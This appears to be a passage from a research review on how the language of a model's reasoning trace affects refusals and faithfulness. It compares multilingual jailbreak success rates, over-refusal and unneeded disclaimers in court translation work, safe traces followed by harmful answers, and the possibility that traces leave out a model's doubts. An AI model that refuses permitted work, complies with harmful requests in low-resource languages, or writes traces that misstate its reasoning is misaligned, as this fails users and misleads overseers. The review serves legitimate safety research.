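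None of these experiments isolates the effect of a language consistency reward on refusals or on either part of faithfulness. They mainly measure accuracy and language. The moral and cultural tests in the Japanese study come closest to measuring safety, but choosing the right moral judgment is different from refusing a harmful request. Comparing R1 with R1-Zero doesn't isolate the effect either, because DeepSeek also trained R1 with a safety reward, based on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. A difference in safety between the two models could come from that training rather than from the language of the traces.

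## How the trace language changes refusals

Models refuse harmful requests more reliably in some languages than in others. Most tests change the language of the prompt, and some change the language of the answer. Very few keep the prompt fixed and change only the language of the reasoning trace. In the largest of these, the trace language made little difference to refusals for most prompt languages.

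### Refusals by prompt language

The prompt language can matter a great deal even when the model writes no trace. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, gave the same harmful requests in five languages to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model without a separate reasoning phase. A classifier then decided whether each reply was a refusal. The compliance rate is the share of requests that the model did not refuse:

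| Prompt language | Compliance rate |
|---|---|
| English | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% |
| Tajik | 92.0% |

None of this is evidence about trace language, because there was no trace. Even with a reasoning model, a test like this could not isolate the effect of the trace language, because translating the request can also change the languages of the trace and the answer.

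English is also not always the safest prompt language. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 model configurations on 315 harmful requests in ten languages, with ten attempts at each. English was the least safe language for 22 configurations, which represent fewer than 22 models because the study counts the same model up to four times with different sampling settings. Sixteen of the 22 were versions of xAI's Grok, which gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones.

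Half of the Grok configurations had no reasoning phase, and their rates were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. The other half must therefore have averaged about 8.6% and 5.8%. The configurations with reasoning were safer in both languages, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the trace language from that of the prompt language.

### The same prompts with different trace languages

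Tam and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took 2,000 toxic prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations and translated them into seven languages. They then prefilled the trace either in English or in the language of the prompt, using the same four models as in their mathematics tests. These are the average attack success rates:

| Prompt language | English trace | Trace in prompt language |
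|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 7.7% | 7.4% |
| Spanish | 12.3% | 13.3% |
| Russian | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Japanese | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| Telugu | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Korean | 4.6% | 3.8% |

In six of the seven languages, the two rates differ by a point or less, and both average 6.5% across those six. The same change of trace language lowered the models' scores on mathematics problems in Swahili by more than 30 points, but it made almost no difference to the Swahili rate here.

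Russian is the exception, with a gap of 4.6 points. Each rate is based on about 8,000 responses, so the gap amounts to roughly 370 extra unsafe answers, too many to attribute to chance. Tam and colleagues don't explain the gap, and they report only averages over the four models, so one model could account for most of it.

The averages don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning in languages other than English and Chinese reduces toxicity. Chinese, Japanese and Korean were the only prompt languages for which attack success was lower when the trace was in the same language. The difference was at most 0.8 points, and the paper's conclusion excludes Chinese.

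The claim is based on two of the four models, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Tam and colleagues report that English traces raised these models' attack success rates by 1 to 3.5 points for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Spanish prompts. The paper doesn't give each model's rates, but if this range is right, the averages imply that English traces sometimes made the other two models, both distilled, safer. For Spanish prompts, English traces lowered the four-model average by 1.0 point, or 4 points in total. If the Qwen models' rates each rose by 1 to 3.5 points, the distilled models' rates would have to have fallen by an average of 3 to 5.5 points.

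Prefilling may also affect refusals for reasons unrelated to language. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) finds that the first part of a trace largely settles whether the model will refuse. The opening words could therefore matter a lot, and the ones Tam and colleagues used differ in meaning as well as language. The English and Russian prefixes mean "okay", while the Spanish and Japanese ones mean "first". Testing several openings in each language, with meanings matched across languages, would have shown how much the wording matters.

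Tam and colleagues also give no attack success rates for traces without a prefix, so the Russian result could mean either that Russian reasoning weakens refusals or that an English opening strengthens them. The rates also describe only the answers, and *ACTR* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model can recognise a danger in its trace and still answer unsafely.

#### A high-stakes choice in English and Japanese

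A much larger effect appears in Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, although this is not a test of refusals. Touchent asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to advise a fictional nuclear-armed country in the last round of a strategy game. The country is already winning, its opponent cannot retaliate, and the model chooses an action on a scale from doing nothing to a nuclear launch. The prompt was in English or Japanese, and an added instruction told the model to do all its reasoning in one of the two languages. The table shows how often it chose to launch, in 30 runs each:

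| Prompt language | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese | 80% | 7% |

The instruction about reasoning made more difference than the prompt language. Touchent concludes that the reasoning language causes the effect, and suggests that Japanese text about nuclear weapons carries stronger moral associations.

One problem with this conclusion is that the model launched in 40% of runs when it got the English prompt with no instruction about language. Telling it to reason in Japanese barely changed that rate, to 37%, while telling it to reason in English raised it to 93%. An order to reason at length in English may push the model towards strategic calculation, which could explain much of the gap between the two instructions.

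The other problem is that the visible reasoning may not be a reasoning trace. The prompt's format put the chosen action before the reasoning field, so the text in that field could not have influenced the choice. Claude may have reasoned beforehand in hidden text, but Touchent could not see what language that text was in. The order also weakens another of the paper's findings. In English, the model launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral vocabulary and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent takes this as a sign that the moral language is more than a justification after the fact, but a model that had just decided not to launch would have good reason to mention civilians.

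Other models did not share the pattern. In the same scenario without the reasoning instruction, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53% of runs in English, 13% in Japanese and 100% in French. GPT-5.2 launched in nearly every run in all four languages tested. Still, the experiment shows that asking a model to reason in another language can change a consequential decision, at least in one model.

### Weak ability that looks like safety

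In the toxic-prompt test, attack success rates were lowest for Telugu and Swahili, the two languages in which the models were worst at mathematics. A model that can barely write Telugu may have a low attack success rate because its answers are useless, even if it doesn't refuse. In that case, the rate could rise as the model's Telugu improved.

Of the two common measures, attack success rate counts a garbled reply as safe because it is not harmful, while compliance rate counts it against the model because it is not a refusal. For Belarusian, Ivanova reports a compliance rate of about 25% and an attack success rate of 16%. Comparing a compliance rate from one study with an attack success rate from another can therefore be misleading, especially for low-resource languages.

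*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 1,800 harmful prompts in each of four Indian languages, worded to make refusal less likely. An AI judge scored each reply on a scale from explicit refusal to a fully harmful answer. Average attack success was 72.3% in Hindi and 58.6% in Punjabi. Mondal and colleagues warn that the lower rate may reflect the models' weak Punjabi rather than better safety training, since short or incoherent replies are less likely to count as harmful.

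The scores for individual models show that this is sometimes true. Here "partial answers" are replies with some usable harmful content that the judge considered incomplete:

| Model | Prompt language | Attack success | Explicit refusals | Partial answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hindi | 71.6% | 15.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Punjabi | 65.1% | 3.4% | 24.6% |
| Llama-3-Nanda-10B-Chat | Hindi | 68.3% | 15.0% | 9.1% |
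| Llama-3-Nanda-10B-Chat | Punjabi | 23.2% | 55.0% | 6.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B refused far fewer requests in Punjabi than in Hindi and gave three times as many partial answers. Attacks still succeeded slightly less often in Punjabi because the model was less able to fully answer the requests it didn't refuse.

By contrast, most of the Punjabi replies from Llama-3-Nanda-10B-Chat, a model trained mainly on Hindi and English, were explicit refusals, so poor writing can't account for its low attack success rate. Some of those refusals might still have resulted from poor comprehension of the requests, which the scores don't measure.

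#### Forcing the answer into English

To test the role of the answer language, Mondal and colleagues kept the prompts for one category of harmful request in Punjabi and told a model to reply in English. Attack success rose from 68.9% to 82.2%, or 24 more harmful answers among 180 prompts.

The model read the same Punjabi requests in both conditions, apart from the added instruction, so it must have understood some requests that it failed to answer harmfully in Punjabi. This fits the idea that weak Punjabi had limited its harmful answers. But the instruction may have had its own effect, because it firmly told the model that it must always respond in English. An equally firm instruction to respond in Punjabi would have been a useful control. The judge might also recognise harmful content more easily in English. Mondal and colleagues compared its scores with human annotators' scores in the four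 Indian languages but not in English.

This experiment concerns only the answer language. Mondal and colleagues did not name the model or report the language of any traces. If the model was a reasoning model, the instruction could have changed the trace language too.

#### Checking for incomprehension

A model can give fewer unsafe answers in a language even when it understands the requests. Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked whether Grok seemed safer in low-resource languages only because it failed to understand what it was asked. They had another model sort Grok's replies by whether they showed incomprehension. Only 2.2% did, and correcting for them changed the unsafe-answer rates by less than one percentage point. Grok's unsafe-answer rate was still 6 to 9 points higher in English than in every low-resource language in the study.

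This check detects confusion, but it might miss a reply that shows understanding of the request and is too vague to be harmful. The researchers also read 300 pairs of prompts and replies from the configurations that were least safe in English. They found that the models complied in detail in English but refused briefly in the low-resource languages, a difference that poor writing does not easily explain. Grok is also much stronger than the models in *IndicSafeEval*, so both results could be correct for the models they cover.

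It remains unclear how many of the safe Telugu and Swahili replies in the toxic-prompt test were refusals. The scoring may also be unreliable. Tam and colleagues had about 112,000 responses to assess, so they presumably used an automated judge. Vij et al. (2026) describe a joint government exercise, led by Singapore, that tested two open-weight models in ten languages. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), automated judges in that exercise disagreed with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. Such errors affect a comparison between Telugu and Spanish prompts more than a comparison between two trace languages for the same Telugu prompt, because in the second comparison the judge usually reads Telugu answers both times.

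### Unnecessary refusals

A model can also have a low attack success rate because it refuses too much. A trace language that makes a model refuse more harmful requests may make it refuse more harmless ones as well. Tam and colleagues tested only toxic prompts, so their results can't show whether this happened.

The best evidence on unnecessary refusals across languages comes from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, where staff use language models to draft translations and summaries of legal documents. Criminal rulings can describe violence and sexual abuse in detail, and models sometimes refuse to process them or add warnings that are not in the original. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, using 100 passages from public rulings, each in German, French, Italian and English. They varied the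 language of the passage, the instruction and the output, which gave 5,200 prompts, and ran each prompt three times.

These are the rates for translation, by the language the model had to write in. A disclaimer is a warning or caveat that the model adds while still doing the task:

| Model | Measure | German | French | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Refusals | 1.9% | 13.6% | 4.6% | 5.4% |
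| GPT-OSS 20B | Refusals | 6.6% | 8.2% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Disclaimers | 11.7% | 8.7% | 4.5% | 12.8% |
| Apertus 70B | Disclaimers | 3.9% | 5.7% | 2.3% | 20.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Disclaimers | 21.4% | 23.4% | 20.2% | 41.2% |

All four languages are high-resource, so a lack of training text is unlikely to explain the differences. The most affected language also varies by model. Llama refused seven times as often when translating into French as into German, while GPT-OSS refused most often in Italian. Apertus and Gemma almost never refused but added far more disclaimers in English. A fifth model, Qwen3 32B, did neither. Wuhrmann and colleagues suggest that each model has its own pattern because developers apply safety training unevenly across languages.

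Writing the instruction in the language of the passage instead of the output language also multiplied the odds of refusal, by about 1.6 for Llama and 2.6 for GPT-OSS. For example, a request to translate a German ruling into French drew more refusals when the instruction was in German than when it was in French. "Prompt language" can therefore refer to the language of either the passage or the instruction.

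About 27% of the variation in whether a model refused or added a disclaimer came from random differences between runs of the same prompt. In a small study that runs each prompt once, some of this variation could easily be mistaken for an effect of language.

Wuhrmann and colleagues did not compare trace languages. GPT-OSS and Qwen3 can both write reasoning traces, and a request for French output might change the language of the trace as well as the answer. To isolate the effect of trace language, the researchers could have prefilled the trace in German and in French while keeping the passage, instruction and output language the same.

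### Safety training with English or native traces

Developers can teach a reasoning model to refuse by training it on examples that each contain a harmful request, a trace that considers it, and a safe answer. To extend this training to Thai, they could translate only the requests or translate the traces too.

Al Sahili, in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, compared these options in a five-week project in early 2026. The examples came from STAR-1, an English set of about 1,000 safety examples with traces. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen that other developers had trained to reason in the user's language. Al Sahili trained three versions of it and tested them in English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and JBB. The table shows the share of safe responses, averaged over the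 five languages:

| Training | StrongREJECT | JBB |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 37.4% | 57.0% |
| English requests and traces | 66.0% | 75.4% |
| Translated requests, English traces | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Translated requests and traces | 82.6% | 84.2% |

In Al Sahili's project, most of the improvement over English-only training came from translating the requests, which added 14.5 points on StrongREJECT and 7.8 on JBB. Translating the traces as well added only 2.1 and 1.0 points. Al Sahili concludes that translating the traces matters, and the version with translated traces did score highest on both tests. But the project was small and used an automated judge, and gains of that size could disappear in a second run. On JBB, the results for Hindi did not always follow the overall pattern.

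The version with translated traces also often did better than the English-only version on English requests. Al Sahili suggests that seeing the same reasoning in several languages teaches a more general habit of refusing. The training could also have made the model refuse more requests of all kinds, including harmless ones. A model that refuses every request would score 100% on both tests, and the project reports no results on harmless requests.

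Al Sahili says translated traces help because the model reasons in Thai when it gets a Thai request, so safety training with English traces doesn't match how it will be used. But the training itself may have removed this mismatch, since a model that has learned from Thai requests paired with English traces could start reasoning in English about Thai requests. The project doesn't report which language the model reasoned in after training, so it's unclear whether the two multilingual versions reasoned in different languages during the tests.

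Results from a model with 1.5 billion parameters are weak evidence of how the trace language changes refusals. A difference of one or two points in such a model is a poor guide even to the direction of the effect in a larger one. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that further training, even on harmless data, shifts the safety of small models more drastically than that of large ones. The effect of reasoning also varies with size. *SafeRBench* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, and found that reasoning made the 0.6B and 235B models less safe but mid-sized models safer.

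No larger study appears to have compared English and native traces in safety training. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) has much more data, with 2,800 queries in each of ten languages, but it supplies no responses to learn from. A systematic review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), groups existing methods by whether they adapt the training data, the training objective or the model's internal workings, and has no category for the language of the trace.

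## Why a safe trace can be followed by an unsafe answer

A reasoning model can write a harmless trace, or even one that identifies the request as dangerous, and still give a harmful answer. *ACTR*, a September 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, finds that this happens more often when the prompt is not in English. Their training method, also called ACTR, rewards a model when its trace and answer agree, and it brought average attack success rates below 2%. They suggest that the model makes less use of its trace when it answers in another language, but this explanation is less convincing than the training results.

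*ACTR* tests Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma4-12B-it in English, Chinese, Korean, Thai, Afrikaans, Nepali and Bengali. The harmful requests come from MultiJail, which has 315 prompts per language, and AdvBench-X, a translated set of about 500. *ACTR* calls all six languages other than English "non-high-resource", but *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced MultiJail, classifies Chinese as high-resource. The original MultiJail has no Nepali or Afrikaans, so those prompts must be later translations, and *ACTR* does not describe their quality.

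### How often trace and answer disagree

This table shows the percentage of prompts that got a safe trace and an unsafe answer:

| Prompt language | Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-X | Gemma4-12B-it, MultiJail | Gemma4-12B-it, AdvBench-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.24% | 0.00% | 1.90% | 0.00% |
| Chinese | 2.54% | 0.00% | 3.17% | 0.38% |
| Korean | 3.81% | 3.81% | 5.40% | 1.35% |
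| Thai | 2.86% | 2.54% | 4.44% | 0.38% |
| Afrikaans | 4.76% | 4.44% | 6.03% | 1.35% |
| Bengali | 5.71% | 8.89% | 6.67% | 1.73% |
| Nepali | 6.67% | 13.97% | 3.81% | 0.77% |

The mismatch is rarest in English for both models. The highest rate, Qwen3-8B's 13.97% for Nepali on AdvBench-X, may not cover all of that dataset, because it equals 44 out of 315 prompts, and 315 is the size of MultiJail. All of Qwen3-8B's nonzero rates on AdvBench-X correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 315, while Gemma's correspond to whole numbers out of 520. The 0.24% for English on MultiJail would be less than one prompt out of 315, and the paper's text gives 0.32% in one place.

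Only a minority of Qwen3-8B's unsafe answers followed a safe trace. The model gave unsafe answers to 27.62% of the Nepali requests in MultiJail, and about a quarter of those answers followed a safe trace. For Gemma in Bengali, 60% of unsafe answers followed a safe trace.

A safe trace also doesn't have to identify any risk. Zhang and colleagues tell their training judge to count a text as safe if it refuses or contains nothing unsafe. If they used the same definition here, a trace that only restates the request and plans a polite reply would count as safe. *Think in Safety* (2025) found much higher mismatch rates in models that also take images, up to 46.6% for QVQ-Preview on one set of harmful requests. The paper observes that in some of these cases the model went straight to a harmful answer without thinking about the danger in any depth.

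Errors by the judge could explain some of the mismatches. In *Beyond Safe Answers*, Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had five people label traces and answers for 100 prompts, then compared automated judges' verdicts with those labels. GPT-4o judged 90% of the answers correctly but only 85% of the traces, and another judge's accuracy fell from 87% on answers to 63% on traces. These error rates are larger than almost every mismatch rate in the table. Judging answers in languages other than English could add further errors. *MPO* (2025), an earlier study of multilingual safety training, translates answers into English before judging them, but *ACTR* doesn't mention doing this.

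An unsafe trace followed by a safe answer seems to be more common than a safe trace followed by an unsafe answer, at least in English. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) call the first a "leak" and the second an "escape". They tested 15 models on English prompts and found that every model's traces were more harmful on average than its answers. When Yun and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on StrongREJECT, 25.2% of responses were leaks and 1.3% were escapes.

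### Exchanging traces on harmful requests

Non-English prompts might lead to more unsafe answers because they produce worse traces. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of exchange that Zhao and colleagues used for mathematics, giving each MultiJail request in another language the trace the model had written for the same request in English. These are the attack success rates:

| Prompt language | Qwen3-8B, own trace | Qwen3-8B, trace from English prompt | Gemma4-12B-it, own trace | Gemma4-12B-it, trace from English prompt |
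|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 9.21% | 10.48% | 6.67% | 6.03% |
| Korean | 14.92% | 15.24% | 8.25% | 8.57% |
| Thai | 13.33% | 11.43% | 6.98% | 6.98% |
| Afrikaans | 15.56% | 14.92% | 9.84% | 8.89% |
| Nepali | 27.62% | 27.94% | 7.62% | 6.67% |
| Bengali | 15.87% | 16.19% | 11.11% | 10.79% |
| Average | 16.09% | 16.03% | 8.41% | 7.99% |

Out of 1,890 answers per model, the exchange removed a net total of one unsafe answer for Qwen3-8B and eight for Gemma. (One passage in the paper gives slightly larger reductions and says they cover seven languages, but the table has six.)

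The exchange is weak evidence about the effect of trace language, because both models often reason in English whatever the prompt language. In many cases the researchers must have replaced one English trace with another. The swap then changed mainly the content, since one trace responded to the request in Nepali and the other to the request in English. In the mathematics exchanges, by contrast, the traces were in different languages, and the trace mattered far more than the prompt language. To learn whether reasoning in Nepali makes answers safer or less safe, the researchers would have had to prefill Nepali traces.

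With English prompts, attack success was 11.75% for Qwen3-8B and 4.76% for Gemma. When the traces from these prompts were used for every language, Qwen3-8B still gave unsafe answers to 27.94% of the Nepali requests. If the answer depended only on the trace, that rate would have been close to 11.75%, so something else must also contribute. It could be the prompt language or the answer language, which changed together. Asking for English answers to the Nepali prompts, while keeping the English traces, would separate the two.

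Most of the gap for Qwen3-8B also comes from Nepali. Without Nepali, the model's average with its own traces would be 13.8%, only two points above the English rate. It was safer in Chinese than in English.

#### What else could affect the answer

Traces still affect refusals. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, generated five traces for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers for each trace. In all four models they tested, including Qwen3-8B, answers that shared a trace varied much less than answers to the same prompt with different traces. Small differences in a trace could greatly change how often a model refused. One distilled model refused in all 15 runs when its trace began by noting that someone was asking how to commit identity theft, but it nearly always complied when it began by trying to figure out how someone might do it.

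But the model can still read the prompt when it writes the answer. *CASE* (2026), which is about faithfulness in general, separates two routes by which a request can influence an answer, one through the trace and one direct. Exchanging the traces leaves the direct route open. There is evidence that this route matters for refusals. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* trained a simple classifier on four models' internal states at the first token of the trace, before the model had reasoned about the request. It predicted the eventual refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

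The direct route may be weaker in some languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* studied three models that write no trace. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. Even when they failed to refuse, their internal states usually still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but the signal of harm was weaker. Strengthening that signal restored many of the refusals. If Qwen3-8B has the same weakness in Nepali, it could identify a danger in its trace and still fail to refuse, even if it uses the trace as much as it does in English.

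The failure could also occur where the trace ends and the answer begins. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) trained a classifier to estimate from a model's internal state how likely the model was to refuse. In several poorly aligned models, the estimate stayed high during the trace and dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. But Qwen3's thinking models showed little or no drop, so this probably doesn't happen in Qwen3-8B.

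### The think gap score

Zhang and colleagues favour a different explanation, that the model draws less on its trace when it answers in another language. They measure this with the think gap score, which is based on attention, the mechanism by which a model brings in information from earlier tokens. For each token of the answer, they calculate how much of the attention output comes from the trace:

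r = ‖output from the trace‖² / ‖output from all earlier text‖²

Here ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. They average r over all the tokens of the answer and the later half of the model's layers to get R. The score for a language is then

think gap score = R(English) − R(other language)

A positive score means the trace contributed less in the other language than in English. If R were 30% for an English request and 26% for the same request in Nepali, the score would be 4 percentage points. The averages over the six languages were 4.05 for Qwen3-8B and 3.79 for Gemma, presumably also in percentage points.

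The ratio r is only loosely a share, because vectors can cancel. If the trace contributes a vector of length 3 and the rest of the text contributes one of length 4 at right angles to it, the total has length 5, and r is 9/25, or 36%. If the rest instead contributes a vector of length 1 in the opposite direction, the total has length 2, and r is 9/4, or 225%.

Languages with higher scores generally had higher attack success rates. Nepali had the highest score and attack success rate for Qwen3-8B, and Bengali had the highest of both for Gemma. This pattern is consistent with neglect of the trace leading to unsafe answers, but the comparison covers only six languages per model. Anything else that gets worse as training text becomes scarcer would also correlate with attack success.

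Unsafe answers could also be the cause of a low R rather than its result, because a harmful answer is usually longer than a refusal. *LaPA²* (2025), a study of controlled text generation, found that attention to a fixed opening text falls as a model writes more, roughly in inverse proportion to length. A long answer would therefore tend to have a low R even if the model used its trace normally, and languages with more unsafe answers would get higher think gap scores because their answers were longer. Bengali and Nepali text often takes more tokens than English, which would add to the effect. Comparing only answers of similar length, such as refusals with refusals, would test for this.

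The paper also gives a proof that a positive score goes with a weaker push towards a safe answer. It assumes that the trace always pushes towards safety, that this push is weaker in the other language, and that everything else affecting the answer is equal in the two languages. Under these assumptions, if the push in Nepali is 90% as strong as in English, R falls to 81% of its English value, because r uses squared lengths. The algebra is sound, but the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. They rule out the possibility that the direct route from the request to a refusal is weaker in the other language, and they don't hold when the trace is harmful. In that case, using the trace less could make the answer safer.

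### Masking neurons

A correlation can't show that using the trace prevents unsafe answers, so Zhang and colleagues also intervened inside the models. They looked for "safety think neurons", which are supposed to carry safety information from the trace to the answer. A neuron here is a single row or column in one of the matrices that control attention. The procedure was as follows:

1. The model answers 700 harmful requests in several languages, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off.
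2. The researchers disable one neuron at a time while the model processes the answer, and measure how much its internal representation changes.
3. In each layer, they take the 3% of neurons with the largest effect when reasoning is on, and remove any that are also in the top 3% when it is off.
4. They disable all the remaining neurons together and measure attack success. As a control, they disable the same number of random neurons in each layer.

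These are the average attack success rates over the seven languages:

| Model | Test | No masking | Random neurons | Safety think neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | AdvBench-X | 10.27% | 10.66% | 16.32% |
| Qwen3-8B | MultiJail | 15.46% | 15.87% | 31.07% |
| Gemma4-12B-it | AdvBench-X | 2.30% | 3.43% | 40.52% |
| Gemma4-12B-it | MultiJail | 7.89% | 9.43% | 51.79% |

The selected neurons matter for refusals, especially in Gemma. Disabling them also raised the think gap score by 0.70 on average, while disabling random neurons barely changed it.

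It is less clear that these neurons work by carrying information from the trace. *Who Transfers Safety?* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, February 2026), which has the same lead author, selected neurons by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, without comparing reasoning on and off. Disabling those neurons raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B on MultiJail from 19.86% to 52.43%, a larger increase than in *ACTR*. Both methods may have found neurons that the model uses for refusing in general. The higher think gap score doesn't settle this, since masking produced more unsafe answers, which are probably longer.

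Disabling the same neurons with the reasoning mode off would be a better test. If attack success rose just as much without a trace, the neurons' effect on refusals would not depend on the trace. The researchers acknowledge that some of the neurons may serve reasoning in general. When they disabled the top 5% instead of the top 3%, Gemma's accuracy on MGSM fell to 83.6%, from about 92% with no neurons disabled.

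### Training for agreement

The ACTR training method uses GRPO. The model makes eight attempts at each harmful request, and GPT-4o-mini classifies each attempt's trace and answer separately as safe, unsafe or invalid. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if both are safe *or both are unsafe*, and 0 otherwise. Training changes only the safety think neurons and uses the 700 requests in the six languages other than English.

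Zhang and colleagues also trained the same number of randomly chosen neurons with the same reward. They measured unnecessary refusals on XSTest, which contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones:

| Model | Training | Attack success, AdvBench-X | Attack success, MultiJail | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 10.27% | 15.46% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Random neurons | 1.34% | 1.90% | 52.0% |
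| Qwen3-8B | ACTR | 0.42% | 1.63% | 6.4% |
| Gemma4-12B-it | None | 2.31% | 7.89% | 4.8% |
| Gemma4-12B-it | Random neurons | 1.13% | 1.86% | 46.8% |
| Gemma4-12B-it | ACTR | 0.93% | 1.72% | 4.8% |

Training random neurons reduced attack success almost as much as ACTR did, so most of that reduction doesn't depend on choosing the right neurons. But the models with randomly chosen neurons refused about half of the harmless requests, far more than the ACTR models did. This difference is the paper's best evidence that the selected neurons are special in some way. ACTR's result on harmless requests is also unusually good for safety training. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* tested six other training methods on Qwen3-8B, and all of them raised refusals of harmless requests by at least 22 points, though on a different and possibly harder set of prompts. The harmless requests used to test ACTR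 came from XSTest, which is in English, so we can't tell from this result whether the trained models refuse more harmless requests in Nepali or Bengali.

The improvement extended to languages outside the training set. Qwen3-8B's attack success rate in Swahili fell from 62.86% to 1.27%. Gemma improved less, for example from 10.79% to 8.57% in Javanese. Accuracy on MGSM rose by 4.2 points for Qwen3-8B and hardly changed for Gemma. Gemma gained 6.6 points on MMMLU, but its scores on that test look unreliable because it got only 4.86% in Thai before training, far below chance.

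#### Whether agreement makes the trace guide the answer

The training probably changed what Qwen3-8B wrote in its traces. The paper presents it as a way to make answers follow the safe judgments already in the traces, which can explain only part of the improvement. Before training, 3.8% of the model's responses on MultiJail, averaged over the seven languages, had a safe trace and an unsafe answer. If training had only made those answers safe, attack success would have fallen from 15.5% to about 11.7%. It fell to 1.6%, so most of the improvement came from requests whose traces were not safe to begin with.

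It isn't obvious why the reward had this effect, since it scores an unsafe trace and unsafe answer as highly as a safe trace and safe answer. Refusing in both may be the easiest way to make them agree. The high number of refusals after training random neurons is consistent with this, since all the training requests were harmful and the reward didn't discourage refusing everything.

A less safe model might respond differently to a reward for agreement between trace and answer. In the responses that Yun and colleagues collected from the distilled 7B model, 94% of safe traces were followed by safe answers, but only 67% of unsafe traces were followed by unsafe answers, so the reward would favour safe traces. But 98% of unsafe answers followed unsafe traces, while only 46% of safe answers followed safe traces, so the same reward would also favour unsafe answers. It is hard to predict which effect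 would be stronger. Yun and colleagues propose a training method that avoids this problem by scoring the trace and the answer separately for safety and adding a term based on the lower score. Zhang and colleagues avoided rewarding only safe answers because they feared that it would lead to unnecessary refusals.

Rewarding agreement between the trace and the answer could also make the trace conform to the answer. The trace comes before the answer, but the model's internal state at the trace's first token already predicts whether it will refuse. A model disposed to comply with a request can earn the reward either by reasoning its way to a refusal and then refusing, or by leaving its doubts out of the trace and then complying. In the second case, the trace and answer agree because both reflect a decision the model had already reached.

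*ACTR*'s results don't distinguish between these outcomes. Agreement would rise in either case. The average think gap score fell by about half in both models after training, which might mean that the answers now draw more on the traces. But the trained models refuse nearly all harmful requests in every language, so their answers are probably more similar in length, and that alone could lower the score.

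Other research suggests that rewarding a trace for agreeing with the answer is a poor substitute for making sure it influences the answer. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) rewarded vision-language models only when the answer was correct and the trace supported it. This helped keep the trace and answer consistent, but the models came to rely on shortcuts, such as following hints that the researchers had added to the input. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) instead measures how much the reasoning contributes to the final answer and adds that to the reward.

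Repeating the exchange of traces on the trained models would test ACTR directly. The researchers could give a model the same harmful request in Nepali twice, once with a trace that argues for refusing and once with a trace that argues for complying. If the trace guides the answer, the model should refuse in the first case and comply in the second. A model that refused both times would be safer, but its refusals would not depend on its trace.

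## How far the answer depends on the trace in each language

Some models rely more on their reasoning traces in languages other than English. When Zhao and colleagues changed a number in the last sentence of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces, the model gave the changed number as its answer in 12% of English cases and 61% of Thai ones. Other models show this pattern weakly or not at all. Resck and colleagues found a related trend on factual questions, and suggest that models follow their reasoning more when they can't recall the answer. This explanation is plausible, but their evidence comes from four small models and depends heavily on two low-resource languages.

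These results concern reliance, not disclosure.

### How researchers test reliance

To test reliance, researchers edit a model's trace and see whether its answer to the same prompt changes. According to Resck and colleagues, the tests come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by Lanham and colleagues. The main kinds of edit are:

- **Cutting.** Zhao and colleagues remove the first, middle or last third of the trace. Resck and colleagues keep only the first third.
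- **Blanking out.** Resck and colleagues replace every character with a dot, which keeps the length of the trace but removes its content.
- **Corrupting.** Zhao and colleagues change a number in the final calculation. Resck and colleagues have another model replace one word with its opposite.
- **Paraphrasing.** Resck and colleagues have another model reword the first three quarters of the trace, then let the original model finish it.

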